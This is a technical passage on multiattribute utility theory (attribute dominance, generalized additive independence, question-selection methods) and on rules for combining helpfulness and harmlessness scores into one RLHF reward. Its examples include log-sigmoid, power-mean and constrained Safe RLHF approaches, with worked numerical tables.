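Here *x*₀ is the worst level of helpfulness and *x*\* the best. The researcher measures the spacing of the helpfulness levels once, and measures the utility of each safety level twice, with helpfulness at its worst and at its best. With five levels of each attribute, this takes 11 gambles. It would take 8 if each attribute were utility independent of the other, and 23 if neither were.

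### When one bad attribute ruins the answer

Some people may feel that a dangerous answer is worthless however helpful it is. Abbas and Howard studied utilities of this kind in *Attribute Dominance Utility* (2005). In the strict version, an answer gets the lowest possible utility if any of its attributes is at its worst level. With two attributes, utility is then a product:

$$u(x,y)=u(x,y^*)\;u(y\mid x)$$

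The first factor is the utility of level *x* when the other attribute is at its best level, *y*\*. The second runs from 0 to 1 and gives the value of *y* when *x* is fixed. It can have a different shape for each *x*, so the attributes don't have to be utility independent.

Abbas illustrates this with an imaginary cancer patient who cares about consumption and quality of life. If either is at its minimum, the outcome is as bad as possible. In his formula, when consumption is at its highest level, life at half the best quality is worth about 59% as much as life at the best quality. When consumption is a tenth of that level, the figure is about 78%. A multiplicative model would give the same percentage at both levels of consumption.

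The strict version is too severe for the medicine question. Because the refusal is at the worst level of helpfulness, it gets the same utility as the dangerous instructions. A one-sided version, in which only harm has this effect, could give both harmful answers 0, the refusal 40 and the helpful, safe answer 100. That would suit someone who thinks a harmful answer is useless, but not the person in Table B, who thinks helpfulness makes a harmful answer worse.

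Dominance also depends on the level of harm. A person may find an answer worthless if it could cause mass casualties, but still value one that carries a risk of minor harm. Researchers therefore have to choose the worst level carefully, as they do for the weights in Table D.

Abbas shows in *An Information Theory For Preferences* that any utility function can be broken down into parts of this kind. The last term in the formula for Table A, 0.5 × *v*ₕ × *v*ₛ, is one such part because it is zero unless the answer has both some helpfulness and some safety.

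### Two other forms

The Choquet integral gives a weight to each set of attributes. For Table A, the weights are 0.1 for helpfulness alone, 0.4 for safety alone and 1 for both. If an answer scores *x* for helpfulness and a higher *y* for safety, its value is:

$$1\times x+0.4\times(y-x)$$

The integral multiplies the score that both attributes reach by the weight for the pair, and the extra safety by the weight for safety alone. It gives an answer that scores 0.5 on each attribute a value of 0.5, whereas the multiplicative formula gives it 0.375. The integral requires that half of the range of helpfulness match half of the range of safety, which the anchor procedure doesn't establish. The usual version also requires that adding an attribute to a set never lower the set's weight, so it can't fit Table B.

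Abbas describes another approach, in which the researcher ranks the answers with a value function and then measures a single utility curve over the value. One example is the description of the person in Table A as someone who adds up points and likes risk. This approach saves effort because the gambles concern only one quantity. But the values and the curve together determine the person's attitude to risk on every attribute, so the researcher can't adjust that attitude for one attribute separately.

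### Generalized additive independence

Under generalized additive independence (GAI), utility is still a sum, but each term can cover a small group of attributes. Fishburn introduced the idea in 1967 under the name "interdependent value additivity". In Gonzales and Perny's example of a meal, the choices of starter and wine each depend on the main course, but the choice of dessert doesn't depend on anything else. The utility of the meal is then the sum of one term for starter and main course, one for main course and wine, and one for dessert.

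The definition extends the gamble test for additive independence. Groups of attributes are generalized additively independent if the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give each combination of levels within each group the same probability. This holds exactly when utility is a sum of one term per group:

$$u(\mathbf{x})=u_1(\mathbf{x}_{I_1})+\dots+u_m(\mathbf{x}_{I_m})$$

The groups of attributes, *I*₁ to *I*ₘ, may overlap. The additive model has one attribute in each group. A model with a single group containing all the attributes can represent any preferences over gambles that follow expected utility.

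Table M shows the invented utilities of a person who cares about helpfulness, safety and length.

**Table M**

| | Harmful | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful, long | 0 | 30 |
| Unhelpful, short | 10 | 40 |
| Helpful, long | 15 | 95 |
| Helpful, short | 20 | 100 |

Helpfulness interacts with both safety and length. Its interaction with safety is again 50, as in Table A. Extra length lowers the value of an unhelpful answer by 10 points, because it is only padding, and the value of a helpful answer by 5. These reductions are the same whether or not the answer is safe, so the groups are helpfulness with safety and helpfulness with length.

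Two coin tosses illustrate the condition. Both give a helpful answer. In the first, the answer is either safe and short or harmful and long, so the expected utility is (100 + 15)/2 = 57.5. In the second, it is either safe and long or harmful and short, so the expected utility is (95 + 20)/2 = 57.5. Both tosses offer the same chances of each combination of helpfulness and safety, and of helpfulness and length, so GAI requires the person to be indifferent between them. The person is indifferent, since the expected utilities are equal.

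Bacchus and Grove (2013, originally 1995) call this conditional additive independence in *Graphical models for preference and utility* and represent it with a graph. Each attribute is a point, and lines connect attributes that may interact. Here, helpfulness is connected to safety and to length, but safety and length are not directly connected. Every path from safety to length passes through helpfulness, so safety and length are additively independent once helpfulness is fixed.

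A group can contain any table, including Table B. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) notes that GAI models don't have to satisfy preferential independence. The better level of helpfulness can therefore depend on safety.

### Why the terms are not unique

In an additive model, a researcher can see from the helpfulness term which level the person prefers and by how much. This may not be possible with a GAI term, because value can move between groups that share an attribute. Table N gives two ways to split the utilities in Table M. An answer's utility is its number in the top half plus its number in the bottom half.

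**Table N**

| Combination | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful, harmful | 0 | 0 |
| Helpful, harmful | 15 | −5 |
| Unhelpful, safe | 30 | 30 |
| Helpful, safe | 95 | 75 |
| Unhelpful, long | 0 | 0 |
| Unhelpful, short | 10 | 10 |
| Helpful, long | 0 | 20 |
| Helpful, short | 5 | 25 |

The second split subtracts 20 points from every helpful answer in the top half and adds them back in the bottom half, so all eight utilities stay the same. This person always prefers the more helpful answer, but someone who looked only at the top half of the second split would think that helpfulness makes a harmful answer worse, as it does for the person in Table B.

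This problem doesn't affect comparisons in which the shared attribute stays the same. Under both splits, safety adds 30 points to an unhelpful answer and 80 to a helpful one, so the interaction is 50 points either way.

Fishburn's decomposition removes the ambiguity by choosing a reference answer and writing each term as the utility of real answers. For these two groups, with *h*, *s* and *l* for helpfulness, safety and length and a zero for the reference levels:

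$$u(h,s,l)=u(h,s,l_0)+[\,u(h,s_0,l)-u(h,s_0,l_0)\,]$$

The subtraction prevents helpfulness from counting twice. With the unhelpful, harmful, long answer as the reference, this gives the first split in Table N. For the helpful, safe, short answer, the first term is 95 and the second is 20 − 15 = 5, for a total of 100. The terms still depend on the reference and on which group comes first, but each number now refers to answers a researcher can ask about.

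### Measuring one group at a time

Braziunas and Boutilier extend the anchor procedure to groups of attributes. Each group's top and bottom anchors are its best and worst combinations of levels when the other attributes are at their reference levels. Local gambles place the group's other combinations between the two anchors, and a few gambles on whole answers put the groups on one scale.

The only attributes outside the group that the local gambles have to specify are those that share some group with an attribute inside it. These are called the conditioning set. For helpfulness and safety, the conditioning set is length, because length shares a group with helpfulness. If tone also mattered but shared a group only with length, it would be outside the conditioning set. The person could then answer questions about helpfulness and safety without knowing the tone, as long as it stayed the same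 in every option.

In Table M, the researcher holds length at "long" to measure helpfulness and safety. The anchors are an unhelpful, harmful answer (0) and a helpful, safe one (95). The person should be indifferent between a helpful, harmful answer and a gamble that gives the top anchor with probability 15/95 and the bottom anchor otherwise, so the helpful, harmful answer has a local value of about 0.16. The unhelpful, safe answer has a local value of 30/95, or about 0.32.

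To measure helpfulness and length, the researcher holds safety at "harmful", which makes the anchors worth 0 and 20. An unhelpful, short answer gets a local value of 10/20 = 0.5, and a helpful, long one gets 15/20 = 0.75. These values depend on the levels in the conditioning set. If the researcher held safety at "safe" instead, the anchors would be worth 30 and 100, and the unhelpful, short answer would get 10/70, or about 0.14. In an additive model, the local values would be the same at both safety levels.

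Two gambles on whole answers then give the top anchors their utilities of 95 and 20, and the researcher can put everything together:

$$u=95\,v_1(h,s)+20\,[\,v_2(h,l)-v_2(h,\text{long})\,]$$

Both bottom anchors are the worst answer, so neither needs a question. With any other reference, each group needs two anchor utilities, one for the top and one for the bottom. An additive model with the same number of terms needs the same number of anchor utilities.

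Utility therefore remains partly separable when attributes interact. The researcher can measure helpfulness and safety together without measuring length, provided that length stays at its reference level. But the researcher cannot learn what safety is worth to this person by asking about safety alone. Safety is worth 30 points in an unhelpful answer and 80 in a helpful one, so a useful report would give both numbers. Helpfulness is harder to summarise because it belongs to two groups, so its value depends on both safety and length.

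Gonzales and Perny's procedure also starts from a reference answer, but all its questions are about whole outcomes. They argue that such questions remain simple because most attributes are the same in every option, whereas Braziunas and Boutilier consider comparisons of whole outcomes unmanageable when there are more than a handful of attributes. The difference between the two approaches is smaller than it seems for AI answers, because a rater who reads a real answer also sees its length and tone, while a car rental company can describe a car's size and price without mentioning its colour. Researchers can still use the conditioning set to identify which attributes they have to hold at particular levels when they write the answers.

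### Choosing which questions to ask

A complete set of local values can take hundreds of gambles, so Braziunas and Boutilier look for the few questions most likely to improve a decision. Braziunas and Boutilier use four kinds:

- A local bound question asks whether the person prefers a combination to a gamble between the group's anchors, such as a helpful, harmful answer to a 30% chance of a helpful, safe one and a 70% chance of an unhelpful, harmful one, if all of them are long.
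- A local comparison question asks which of two combinations in the same group the person prefers.
- An anchor bound question asks whether the person prefers a group's anchor, as a whole answer, to a gamble between the best and worst answers of all.
- An anchor comparison question asks the person to choose between anchors from different groups.

One way to choose among questions is by their expected value of information. The researcher starts with a probability distribution over the person's possible utilities. The value of a yes-or-no question is the expected utility of the best choice after hearing the reply, minus the expected utility of the best choice now:

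$$P(\text{yes})\max_{\mathbf{x}}E[u(\mathbf{x})\mid\text{yes}]+P(\text{no})\max_{\mathbf{x}}E[u(\mathbf{x})\mid\text{no}]-\max_{\mathbf{x}}E[u(\mathbf{x})]$$

Suppose a developer has to choose between a refusal with a utility of 40 and a cautious partial answer whose utility is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Without more information, the partial answer is better because its expected utility is 50. The developer can first ask whether the partial answer's utility is above 40. The reply is yes 60% of the time, and the developer then chooses the partial answer, which now has an expected utility of 70. If the reply is no, the developer chooses the refusal. Asking the question therefore raises the expected utility by 8 points, to 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58. Asking whether the partial answer's utility is above 80 would gain nothing, because even after a no its expected utility would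 be 40, the same as the refusal's.

Braziunas and Boutilier tested this method on a car rental problem with 26 attributes, which allow almost 62 billion combinations. The GAI model had 13 groups of up to five attributes and 378 numbers to measure. Simulated users answered 100 local questions each. Choosing questions by their expected value cut the error in the recommendation by at least half after 50 questions, while choosing the group and combination at random cut it by at most 20% after 100. Finding each question took about a second. However, Braziunas and Boutilier assumed the anchor utilities were already known, so they left out the questions about whole cars, which are the hardest for people to answer.

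Minimax regret needs no probabilities. The regret of an option is the most utility the person could lose by getting it instead of the best alternative, given their answers so far. The researcher recommends the option with the smallest such loss:

$$\min_{\mathbf{x}}\;\max_{\mathbf{x}'}\;\max_{u\in U}\,[\,u(\mathbf{x}')-u(\mathbf{x})\,]$$

*U* contains every utility function that fits the person's answers. In the example with the refusal, the recommendation is the partial answer because choosing it could lose at most 40 points, while choosing the refusal could lose up to 60. If the person then says the partial answer is worth less than 50, the recommendation changes to the refusal, which could now lose at most 10.

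Braziunas and Boutilier choose the next question by comparing the current recommendation with the alternative that could beat it by the most, then asking about the number that contributes most to the gap. They tried six combinations of question types on the car problem and on a database of 186 apartments. The apartment model had eight attributes, five groups and 156 numbers. On the car problem, every strategy except the one limited to local comparisons cut the largest possible loss from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Local comparisons, which are easier to answer, were very effective for about the first ten questions. Only the strategies that included questions about anchors brought the loss to zero.

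These users were simulated too, and their responses always matched their utilities. Real people are less consistent, particularly about gambles. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* shows that the standard procedure can be incompatible with cumulative prospect theory, which describes people's choices under risk better than expected utility does. Comparing answers without gambles avoids that problem but gives only a ranking.

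### What larger groups cost

Braziunas and Boutilier (2006), in *Preference Elicitation and Generalized Additive Utility*, acknowledge that the flexibility of GAI "comes at the cost of much more complex elicitation". That complexity depends mostly on the size of the largest group. Table O shows how many gambles it would take to measure five attributes with five levels each, if the groups don't overlap and the worst answer is the reference.

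**Table O**

| Groups | Local gambles | Gambles on whole answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five single attributes | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| One pair and three single attributes | 32 | 4 | 36 |
| Two pairs and one single attribute | 49 | 3 | 52 |
| One group of three and two single attributes | 129 | 3 | 132 |
| One group of four and one single attribute | 626 | 2 | 628 |
| One group of five | 0 | 3,123 | 3,123 |

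Gonzales and Perny consider measuring groups of more than three attributes unreasonable in practice. The car rental model had groups of up to five, which is feasible only if the researcher doesn't need every number.

Allowing every pair of attributes to interact requires fewer utilities than using one large group, but it removes the advantage of local questions. With five attributes, there are ten pairs, and the researcher needs the utilities of the 180 answers that differ from the reference in one or two attributes. Every attribute shares a group with every other, so the conditioning set of each pair contains all three remaining attributes.

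### Choosing the groups

A researcher has to decide which attributes belong together before asking any of these questions. Braziunas and Boutilier take the groups as given in both experiments and leave finding them to later work. A researcher can test a proposed grouping with coin tosses like those for Table M, or by repeating a local gamble after changing an attribute outside the group and its conditioning set. If the person's answer changes by more than ordinary error, the groups are probably too small.

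The groups can also be learned from data. In *Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making*, Herin, Perny and Sokolovska (2024) break utility down into effects of single attributes, pairs and larger sets, and look for a solution in which most of these effects are zero. The nonzero effects of pairs and larger sets show which attributes interact. In *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings*, Bigot, Fargier and colleagues learn groups from rankings, and prove that the time this takes grows manageably if there is a known limit on group size. A ranking leaves more freedom in choosing the utilities, which allows smaller groups, but it can hide an interaction that matters for gambles. The ranking in Table A, for instance, needs no groups.

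Leaving out a small interaction may cause only small errors. If a researcher treated length as a separate attribute in Table M and used the worst answer as the reference, the model would overvalue the two helpful, short answers by 5 points and get the other six right. Leaving out the interaction between helpfulness and safety would make the model undervalue both helpful, safe answers by 50 points. It would still rank all eight answers correctly, so a test based on rankings would not reveal the error.

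As with Table A, the mistake would appear when the AI had to decide whether to risk an answer. The person in Table M would want the AI to attempt a short, helpful answer rather than give a short refusal if its chance of recognising the danger was above 25%. Under the model without the interaction, that threshold would be 67%.

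## Combining attribute scores into one training reward

RLHF needs a single number for each answer, so developers who have measured helpfulness and harmlessness separately must combine the scores before training. The rule they choose determines how much of one attribute can make up for a lack of the other.

Training also includes a penalty that keeps the language model close to its original behaviour, so it doesn't simply pick the answer with the highest reward. In the ideal result, the probability of answer *y* to request *x* is:

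$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *π*₀ is the original model's probability, *R* is the combined reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. If *β* is 1 and one answer's reward is 1 point higher than another's, training multiplies the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by about 2.7. The result of training therefore depends on the size of the differences between rewards as well as their order.

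### Weighted sums

The usual rule multiplies each attribute's score *r* by a weight and adds up the results:

$$R=\sum_i w_i\,r_i$$

Xiong and Singh (2025) say in *Projection Optimization* that nearly all earlier work on RLHF with several objectives combines them in this way. The rule leaves out interactions between attributes, so an extra point of helpfulness adds the same reward to a safe answer as to a harmful one.

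A weighted sum can also fail to favour a balanced answer. Suppose one answer scores 3 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, a second scores 9 and −3, and a third scores −3 and 9. With equal weights, all three tie. Putting more weight on either attribute ranks the answer that scores 9 on it first, so no choice of weights ranks the balanced answer above both others.

### Sums of log-sigmoid scores

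Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, want answers that are good on every attribute. They count an answer as good on an attribute if a rater would prefer it to a reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of this is the sigmoid function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) of the answer's lead over the reference. Multiplying the chances for all the attributes and taking the logarithm gives the reward:

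$$R=\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Suppose we measure scores from the reference and compare two answers whose scores both sum to 6. An answer with scores of 3 and 3 has a 95% chance of being good on each attribute and a 91% chance of being good on both, so its reward is about −0.10. An answer with scores of 9 and −3 is almost certain to be good on the first attribute but has only a 5% chance of being good on the second, so its reward is about −3.05. With *β* = 1, training with the log-sigmoid rule multiplies the frequency of the balanced answer relative to the other by about 19, while training with the plain sum leaves their relative frequency unchanged.

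The log-sigmoid curve flattens for answers that score above the reference. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare an answer that beats the reference 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. Training on raw scores multiplies the odds of getting the second answer instead of the first by 10, although people would see little difference between them. The log-sigmoid rule multiplies the odds by 1.01. Bradley-Terry scores measure how predictably raters choose, and the flattening partly corrects for this.

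Multiplying the chances is correct only if raters' judgements of the attributes are independent for a given answer. Suppose half of raters find an answer helpful and half find it harmless. Multiplying gives 25% who find it both. The true figure would be 50% if the same raters made both favourable judgements, which a strong halo effect could cause, and zero if different raters made them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues acknowledge that separate reward models can't measure this overlap.

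They tested the rule on the comparisons Bai and colleagues had released. They trained a 220-million-parameter reward model for each attribute, then used the combined reward to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For the plain sum, they tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the best. They scored the answers with a larger reward model, trained on the same preference data but not used in RLHF. The log-sigmoid rule did better than the plain sum whatever the strength of the penalty. It also did better when they skipped RLHF and picked the best of up to 191 answers from the original model.

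An answer counted as a win in these tests only if it beat the original model's median on both attributes. This criterion rests on the same assumption as the rule, that an answer has to be good on every attribute. Someone willing to accept slightly more risk for much more help would consider some of the losses improvements. The judge was also trained on the same dataset as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors.

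The reference answers work like weights. A lower reference for one attribute makes its curve flatten sooner, so more of the training goes towards the other attribute. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set the references partly based on which weights had worked best for the plain sum. When a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness worked best in RLHF, they raised the helpfulness reference from the original model's median to its 75th percentile.

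### Inada-style transformations

Economists sometimes assume that a utility function satisfies the Inada conditions. More of a good is always better, but each extra unit adds less, until further units add almost nothing. The first units, at the point of having none, are worth an unlimited amount. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, use these conditions as the model for a rule in which shortfalls count most. In the version they settled on, the transformed score is:

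$$T(r)=\begin{cases}\ln(1+r-\tau) & r>\tau\\ b\,(r-\tau) & r\le\tau\end{cases}$$

Here *τ* is the lowest acceptable score and *b* is the penalty for each point below it. The rule is only loosely based on the Inada conditions, because the penalty per point stays constant below *τ* instead of growing without limit.

They transformed harmlessness and left helpfulness as it was, with *τ* = 0 and *b* = 2. An answer with 3 for each attribute then gets 3 + ln 4 = 4.39, and one with 9 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness gets 9 − 6 = 3. The balanced answer scores higher, but enough helpfulness could still outweigh the harm. With 11 for helpfulness instead of 9, the harmful answer would get 5 and score higher than the balanced one. This couldn't happen under the log-sigmoid rule, where −3 for harmlessness lowers the reward by 3.05 however helpful the answer is.

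The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, on the comparisons from Bai and colleagues. They had the larger Gemma 2 27B judge its answers against those of a model trained on an unweighted sum. Leaving out ties, the judge preferred the new model 75% of the time for harmlessness and 52% of the time for helpfulness. But 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so the new model won only about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and lost about 11%. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report the same figures in the 2026 workshop version.

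The comparison gave the new rule an advantage, because the researchers searched for the settings of *τ*, *b* and the curve that gave the highest average win rate but didn't try different weights for the plain sum. The plain sum had produced a poor model. When asked what besides food makes up a culture, it gave a few pleasantries and then a string of disclaimers about not being a doctor. Part of the new rule's improvement may come from avoiding this failure, and better weights for the plain sum might have avoided it too.

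The curve seems to have contributed little. When the researchers kept the double penalty below the threshold but replaced the curve above it with a straight line, the win rates were 65% for harmlessness and 60% for helpfulness, so the average fell only from 63.5% to 62.5%. When they kept the curve but removed the extra penalty, the model became so evasive that its helpfulness win rate dropped to 7%. It isn't obvious why a smaller penalty for harm should make a model more evasive, and the researchers acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the settings.

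### A sum of curves is still a sum

Both rules seem to make one attribute's value depend on the other, because they make it harder for a good score on one to offset a bad score on the other. Table P shows the log-sigmoid rule applied to the four kinds of answer when each attribute scores either −3 or 3.

**Table P**

| Answer | Chance of being good on both | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful, harmful | 0.2% | −6.10 |
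| Helpful, harmful | 4.5% | −3.10 |
| Unhelpful, safe | 4.5% | −3.10 |
| Helpful, safe | 90.7% | −0.10 |

Helpfulness raises a harmful answer's chance of being good on both attributes by 4 percentage points and a safe answer's by 86, which is a large interaction. But the rule trains on the logarithm of that chance, and helpfulness adds exactly 3 to the logarithm for either answer. The interaction is therefore removable, and taking the logarithm removes it.

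With *β* = 1, training therefore favors detail just as strongly among harmful answers as among safe ones. It multiplies the ratio of detailed instructions for taking the two medicines to the vague assurance by 20, whereas the person in Table B would want that ratio to fall.

The Inada-style rule has the same limit, because it also transforms each score separately and then adds the results. In both rules, the designer chooses a curve for each attribute. The curve can make the first points of safety worth more than later ones, but it can't make safety worth more in a helpful answer than in an unhelpful one.

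Taking the logarithm also changes how the model treats risk. Adding 8 to every utility in Table A, which the scale permits, gives 8, 18, 48 and 108. Helpfulness then multiplies the utility by 2.25 and safety multiplies it by 6, so a product fits this person's utilities exactly. Training on the product would lead the model to attempt a full answer about the medicines whenever its chance of recognising the danger was above 33%, as the person wants. Training on the logarithm of the product would raise that threshold to 55%.

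### Power means

Xiong and Singh study a rule that does contain an interaction:

$$R=\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,r_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\le 1$$

The weights *α* add up to 1, and the designer can change the exponent *p*. At *p* = 1, the rule is a weighted sum. Lower values of *p* give more influence to the attribute with the lowest score. At minus infinity, the reward equals the lowest score, which resembles attribute dominance. In that case, raising helpfulness from 1 to 5 adds 4 to the reward if safety scores 5, but nothing if safety scores 1.

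Power means require scores of zero or more, and their results depend on where zero is set. Consider again the answer that scores 3 on both attributes and the one that scores 9 and −3. Adding 3 to every score gives 6 and 6 for the first answer and 12 and 0 for the second. With equal weights and *p* close to 0, the power mean is approximately the square root of the scores' product, so the rewards are about 6 and 0. If we add 13 instead, they are about 16 and 14.8. Bradley-Terry comparisons don't determine which constant to add. Xiong and Singh choose it by assuming a known baseline model whose average score on each attribute equals a fixed value.

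Their method also averages each attribute's scores across a model's answers before combining them. Suppose half of a model's answers are helpful but dangerous, scoring 9 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and the other half are harmless but useless, scoring 1 and 9. Both averages are 5, so the method ranks this model above one whose answers all score 4 on both attributes, even at the most cautious setting of *p*.

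The method turns the problem into a series of weighted sums, which take much less computation to optimise. Xiong and Singh suggest setting the weights by counting how often people report each objective as a reason for their preferences. But as with the keyword counts in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an attribute could come up often without mattering much.

### A limit on harm

Another approach is to make a model as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm below a limit. *Safe RLHF* trains a reward model *r* on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model *c* on the harmlessness ones, then solves:

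$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d$$

Here *θ* stands for the language model's parameters, the averages are over its answers, and *d* is the limit. The cost model also learns from labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that these labels push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, whereas it has no particular meaning in ordinary Bradley-Terry scores.

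During training, the algorithm maximises the reward minus a penalty, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes as:

$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,\big(c(x,y)-d\big)$$

The multiplier *λ* rises while average harm is above the limit and falls while it is below. The algorithm divides by 1 + *λ*, so *λ* = 4 gives harmlessness 80% of the weight and helpfulness 20%. Nobody has to choose these percentages, but they don't measure what people value, because they depend on the limit, the requests in the training set and how easily the model can avoid harm.

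At any moment in training, the model is learning from a weighted sum, so the attributes of an answer don't interact. But because the limit applies to average harm, the value of making one answer safer depends on the model's other answers. It matters a lot if they are too harmful on average, and not at all if they are comfortably within the limit.

An average can also hide serious failures. If 90 answers have a cost of −1 and 10 have a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero even though a tenth of the answers are unsafe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) separately argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely a trained model is to stay within the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes newer versions that address these problems. One requires high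 confidence that the model meets the limit, and another constrains the whole distribution of costs.

*BeaverTails* (2023) applied Safe RLHF to Alpaca-7B, an early open model, and found that the model's answers to prompts designed to provoke harm were then scored as less harmful. The scores came from a cost model, so they show that the training worked as intended but not that people would find the answers safer.

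### Weights that depend on the request

Some reward models choose the weights after reading the request:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,r_i(x,y)$$

ArmoRM, a reward model with a separate score for each attribute, works this way. So does the reward model in *Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which was built for models that answer questions about images. *Pragma-VL* used GPT-4o to rate answers from six models for helpfulness and harmlessness, from −2 to 2, and to choose one of five fixed weightings. The weightings range from 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.0 for harmlessness to the reverse, and neutral requests get 0.5 for each.

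The weighting can decide which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose detailed but dangerous instructions score 2 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and a refusal scores −1 and 2. The instructions win by 2 to −1 if only helpfulness counts, but the refusal wins by 0.5 to 0 at equal weights. The ranking can therefore depend on whether GPT-4o detects the risk in the request. If it classified the question about the two medicines as harmless and put all the weight on helpfulness, the danger in the answer would not lower the reward.

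GPT-4o rated each answer five times. Wen and colleagues treated variation in its ratings as a sign of uncertainty, so they shifted weight towards the attribute whose ratings varied less. This may make the labels more stable, but the consistency of GPT-4o's ratings doesn't measure how much people value an attribute. For example, a wrong dose can be hard to spot and still matter more than anything else in the answer.

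Wen and colleagues' reward model learned the attribute scores and their weighted total together. When two answers' labels differed by at least 2 points, it ranked them correctly by weighted total 96.3% of the time, compared with 79.1% for a model that learned only the total. However, GPT-4o's ratings and the researchers' formula determined the correct ranking, so the result shows that a network can learn this rule but doesn't show whether people agree with it.

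Weights that vary with the request can represent someone who cares more about safety in medical questions. But the reward for any one question is still a weighted sum of the attribute scores, so it can't represent the person in Table B.

### One label for everything

Developers can also avoid stating a rule by merging the attributes into one label before they train a reward model. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, has separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but a popular version keeps only which of two answers is "chosen" and which is "rejected". Merging still applies a rule, with weights that people who download the labels can't see.

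In 2026, *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 random pairs from this version with other reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose model not trained on UltraFeedback, agreed with the labels on 73.0% of pairs. ArmoRM with its usual weights agreed on 74.6%. ArmoRM's safety score alone agreed on 45.2%, below the 50% that guessing would give (p = 0.033).

The paper interprets this as a sign that the labels contain a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. The labels do seem to track general quality much better than safety, which is unsurprising because safety wasn't one of the four scores. But 45.2% is close to chance, and in many of the random pairs both answers may be perfectly safe, which leaves little difference for a safety score to detect.

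The result also gives no evidence that helpfulness and safety interact in what people value. Someone who always adds 90 points for helpfulness and 10 for safety would produce labels that agree with a helpfulness score and often disagree with a safety score. To find an interaction, researchers would have to check whether helpfulness affects the labels less when both answers are harmful than when both are safe.

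### Reward models trained on both attributes

Another way to merge attributes is to train one reward model on both the helpfulness and the harmlessness comparisons. To measure what this loses, Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models, using six small networks, three random starting points for each, and three kinds of data (helpfulness only, harmlessness only, or both). On helpfulness tasks, the jointly trained model also got right an average of 57% of the test items that at least one of the single-attribute models got right. On harmlessness tasks, the average was 62%.

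These percentages make the loss look worse than it is. If all three models guessed at random between two answers, the joint model would keep 50%. The measure also requires the joint model to match two specialists with opposite habits. Table Q shows their accuracy on XSTest, which mixes requests a model should refuse with safe ones that look dangerous. The last column averages the other two.

**Table Q**

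| Training data | Should refuse | Should answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

The harmlessness models favoured refusing almost every request, and the helpfulness models favoured answering almost every request. On nearly every item at least one of the two was right, but neither could distinguish requests that should be refused from those that should be answered. The joint models could do so to some extent, although by Tanwar and Atanasova's measure they had lost part of what the single-attribute models had learned.

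The joint models did worse elsewhere. On one set of adversarial tests, where the worse answer looks helpful but isn't, they were right 21% of the time, about the same as the helpfulness models, compared with 65% for the harmlessness models.

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the cause inside the networks. About half of the neurons most active for one attribute were also among the most active for the other, compared with the 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the joint models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one attribute changed accuracy by about 1 point or less. They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the joint model. On harmlessness tasks, the activity from the two specialists usually pushed the joint model in opposite directions, which suggests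 that the attributes were competing for the same neurons. This pattern was almost absent on helpfulness tasks.

This interference happens within a network, and we can't infer from it whether people's values interact. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers judged helpfulness in some conversations and harmlessness in others, and never had to say how much help would make up for a given harm. The person in Table A and the person who always values helpfulness at 40 and safety at 60 would have given the same labels, so a network trained on either person's labels would have the same interference.

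### What comparisons can identify

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) work out how far enough comparisons can recover the attributes when merged labels hide them. A person comparing two options can give one of four replies: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they can't be compared. The last reply is for conflicts, such as when one option is faster and the other is safer.

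In their model, the replies depend on two quantities. If *δᵢ* is the first option's lead on objective *i*, these are the total lead and the amount of conflict:

$$S=\sum_i\delta_i,\qquad D=\sqrt{\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2}$$

Here *δ̄* is the average lead. A large positive *S* makes the person likely to choose the first option, and a large negative *S* makes them likely to choose the second. A large *D* makes them likely to say the options can't be compared.

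Drago and colleagues prove that, if the comparisons are varied enough, the replies determine each option's total utility, apart from a constant, but much less about the separate objectives. With two objectives, we can't tell which is which, or whether the person sees large conflicts and tolerates them or sees small ones and is sensitive to them. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit equally well. For example, leads of 2, −1 and −1 give the same *S* and *D* as leads of 1.73, −1.73 and 0, and the objectives can be changed to turn the first set of leads into the second without affecting any reply.

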